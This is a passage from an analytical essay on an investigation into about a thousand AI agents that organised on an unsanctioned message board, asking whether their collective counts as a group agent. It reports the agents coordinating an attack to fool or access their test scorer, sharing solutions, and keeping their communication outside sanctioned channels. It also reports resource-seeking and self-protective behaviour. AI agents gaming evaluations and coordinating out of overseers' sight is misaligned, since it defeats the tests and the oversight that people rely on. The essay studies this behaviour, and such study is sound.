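Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing its own test. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left.

The agent that wrote "We should obey collective" had promised to take part in one of these experiments, but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chances by seeing the answer and that the results could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the rest of its budget, but concluded, "We'll honor." Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

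An agent that called itself 49903 had been the first to propose experiments of this kind, and several others had tried them. Unlike them, it called off its own experiment when its turn came, because it judged that the others already had enough evidence and that the risk to its own test was too great.

The agents may have given up less in these sacrifices than the language suggests, since most volunteers thought they were going to fail anyway. Suppose an agent gives itself a 2 per cent chance of passing and expects its experiment to raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.02 expected passes to gain 2 for the others, so it should volunteer even if it values another agent's pass at only slightly more than a hundredth of its own. A sacrifice by an agent with a very large budget left would be harder to explain this way. One such agent decided that sacrifice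 was "rational", but only after telling itself that its own prospects might already be close to nothing, and the investigators could not find out what happened next.

The agents' reasons for joining the attack were also mostly about their own tests. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective.

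The agents regularly shared discoveries that were no use to themselves, and very few asked for anything in return. They could have worked only on their own tests while encouraging others to do the research that everyone needed, but the investigators noticed no agent free-riding in this way.

### Authority without a group agent

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) argues that the group acquired authority over its members without becoming a full group agent. He calls the group "the Board" to distinguish it from the message board it used. The agents created its conventions and commitments by replying to and copying one another. Agents that arrived later found these already in place and treated them as reasons for acting. Grinbaum calls this *self-transcendence*, meaning that the members produce an order that then constrains them as though it came from above.

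This authority consisted in how the agents behaved, and Grinbaum does not think it was legitimate. The Board also had no stable membership, no unified way of making decisions and no way for others to hold it responsible. Grinbaum compares it to a queue or a market, which exists only through what people do but still constrains each of them.

Authority over members is weak evidence that a group has an ego. A queue can make a hungry person wait for an hour, but it has no desires. The July group was closer to an agent than a queue is, because its members shared an aim, pooled what they learned and changed their methods when one failed. On 11 July hundreds of them dropped other projects within hours to join the attack. But on Pettit's account a group agent needs a voice that its members accept as speaking for it, and no agent's post counted as a decision of the whole group. The small team with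 the missing file, which had an owner, a rule and a way of seeking agreement, is a better candidate for a group agent than all 1,200 agents together.

Grinbaum also describes how people turned the agents into a single character. Within days of the investigation's release, journalists were writing about a "swarm", a "hive mind" and a "hierarchical quasi-government". The paper's title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to commit a sin together. Grinbaum thinks people may eventually give the Board a similar founding scene, as Rousseau's pact does for a people, although the records contain none. This is some evidence that people find it easier to picture one mind than a thousand loosely connected ones. It doesn't show that they imagined the group's authority, which Grinbaum finds in the agents' own reasoning.

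In October 2026 Morris argued that the group was a tribe and not a swarm. The records support at least part of that contrast. An ant can help its colony without any idea of the colony, but these agents knew one another by name, kept promises, and argued about what they owed the group. But "tribe" may suggest too much, because tribes usually have a shared history and last for generations. These agents had known one another for a few days at most, and about 95 per cent of them were copies of the same model.

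### Reasons for doubt

Grinbaum points out that the agents had learned words such as "commitment", "veto" and "sacrifice" from human writing. A language model on a message board with others may write like a member of a team because human teams write that way, so the word "sacrifice" does not prove that an agent gave up something it valued. Borrowed words can still have real effects, as when the agent that wanted to send the email dropped the idea after the veto.

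The agents may also have learned to cooperate in training. One researcher told the investigators that developers had trained the agents to work with others in some situations. An agent that wrote "We should obey collective" might then have been following the group's instructions much as it would follow a user's. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigation did not cover that period, so it does not show how much of the July group's organisation was new.

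The agents' similarity is another possible explanation. If hundreds of copies of one model face the same obstacle and read the same messages, many will reach the same conclusion without group pressure. The 97 agents that wanted information about the scorer might have joined the attack for that reason alone. The reluctant volunteer is better evidence of social authority, because it was inclined to refuse and another agent appealed to its promise.

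The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. They found that it often adopted the agents' point of view, and they worried that it might exaggerate how well the agents had coordinated. About 5 per cent of the agents in the group were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Grinbaum notes that an agent's written reasoning does not always reveal what caused its behaviour.

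### Which kinds of ego the group had

The group had some self-representation. Its members described it as a collective, kept track of who was doing what, and wrote reports on its progress. But these were the members' own descriptions, and none had official standing. The records give no reason to think the group had a felt self. Agents wrote things like "OH MY GOD!" when they discovered the board, but a language model can produce such phrases whether or not it feels anything. Grinbaum denies that AI agents have felt selves.

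The signs of instrumental self-preservation are clearer. Agents backed up their notes, handed over unfinished projects and guarded against impersonation. When one volunteer failed to return from an experiment, others warned everyone not to repeat it. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators classified, 66 were interested in gaining shared resources or access. Bostrom argued that agents with almost any goal would have reason to seek such things. All of this helped the agents with their tests, so they could have done it without the group valuing itself.

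It is harder to say whether the group had interests of its own. On a simple desire theory, failing to fool the scorer was bad for the group if the group itself wanted to succeed. But if it was too loosely organised to have desires, only the individual agents had aims. Takahashi's proposal also requires the group or some part of it to be capable of consciousness, and nobody has established that for these agents.

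The agents kept working for days after they had found the answers they needed, because they thought they still had a problem to solve. They feared a scorer that would read their records, and did not know that OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer. They could have passed by submitting the answers they had found in the first hours. A cynic might take the extra days of work as a sign that the group had a final self-regarding goal, but a group that cared only about its members' tests would also have kept working.

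Other evidence suggests that the members did not value the group's survival for its own sake. They recruited volunteers to get information, even when this meant losing members. The investigators do not mention a wish to keep the board going when they explain why agents joined the attack. Some of the group's practices did outlast its early members. After 13 July, another set of agents rediscovered the board and started signing their messages too, but a useful habit can spread without anyone wanting the group to continue.

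The group's decline reveals little, because the group had no chance to disband on its own. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven the analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group probably shut them down. If the agents had passed their tests and still had computing power left, they might have gradually left or found a new purpose for the board.

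Researchers could investigate this by adapting the successor test. They could let a similar group form in a closed environment, then offer every member a guaranteed pass if the group disbanded. Refusals would suggest that the members valued the group for some reason other than passing, though agents might also refuse because they distrusted the offer or wanted to help others later. Repeating the experiment with solvable tests, with different models, and with agents that had never trained together would help separate the effects of the group from those of the task and the training. The original group would be hard to recreate because OpenAI has deactivated the model that made up most of it. OpenAI told the investigators that even its own researchers could not use the model.
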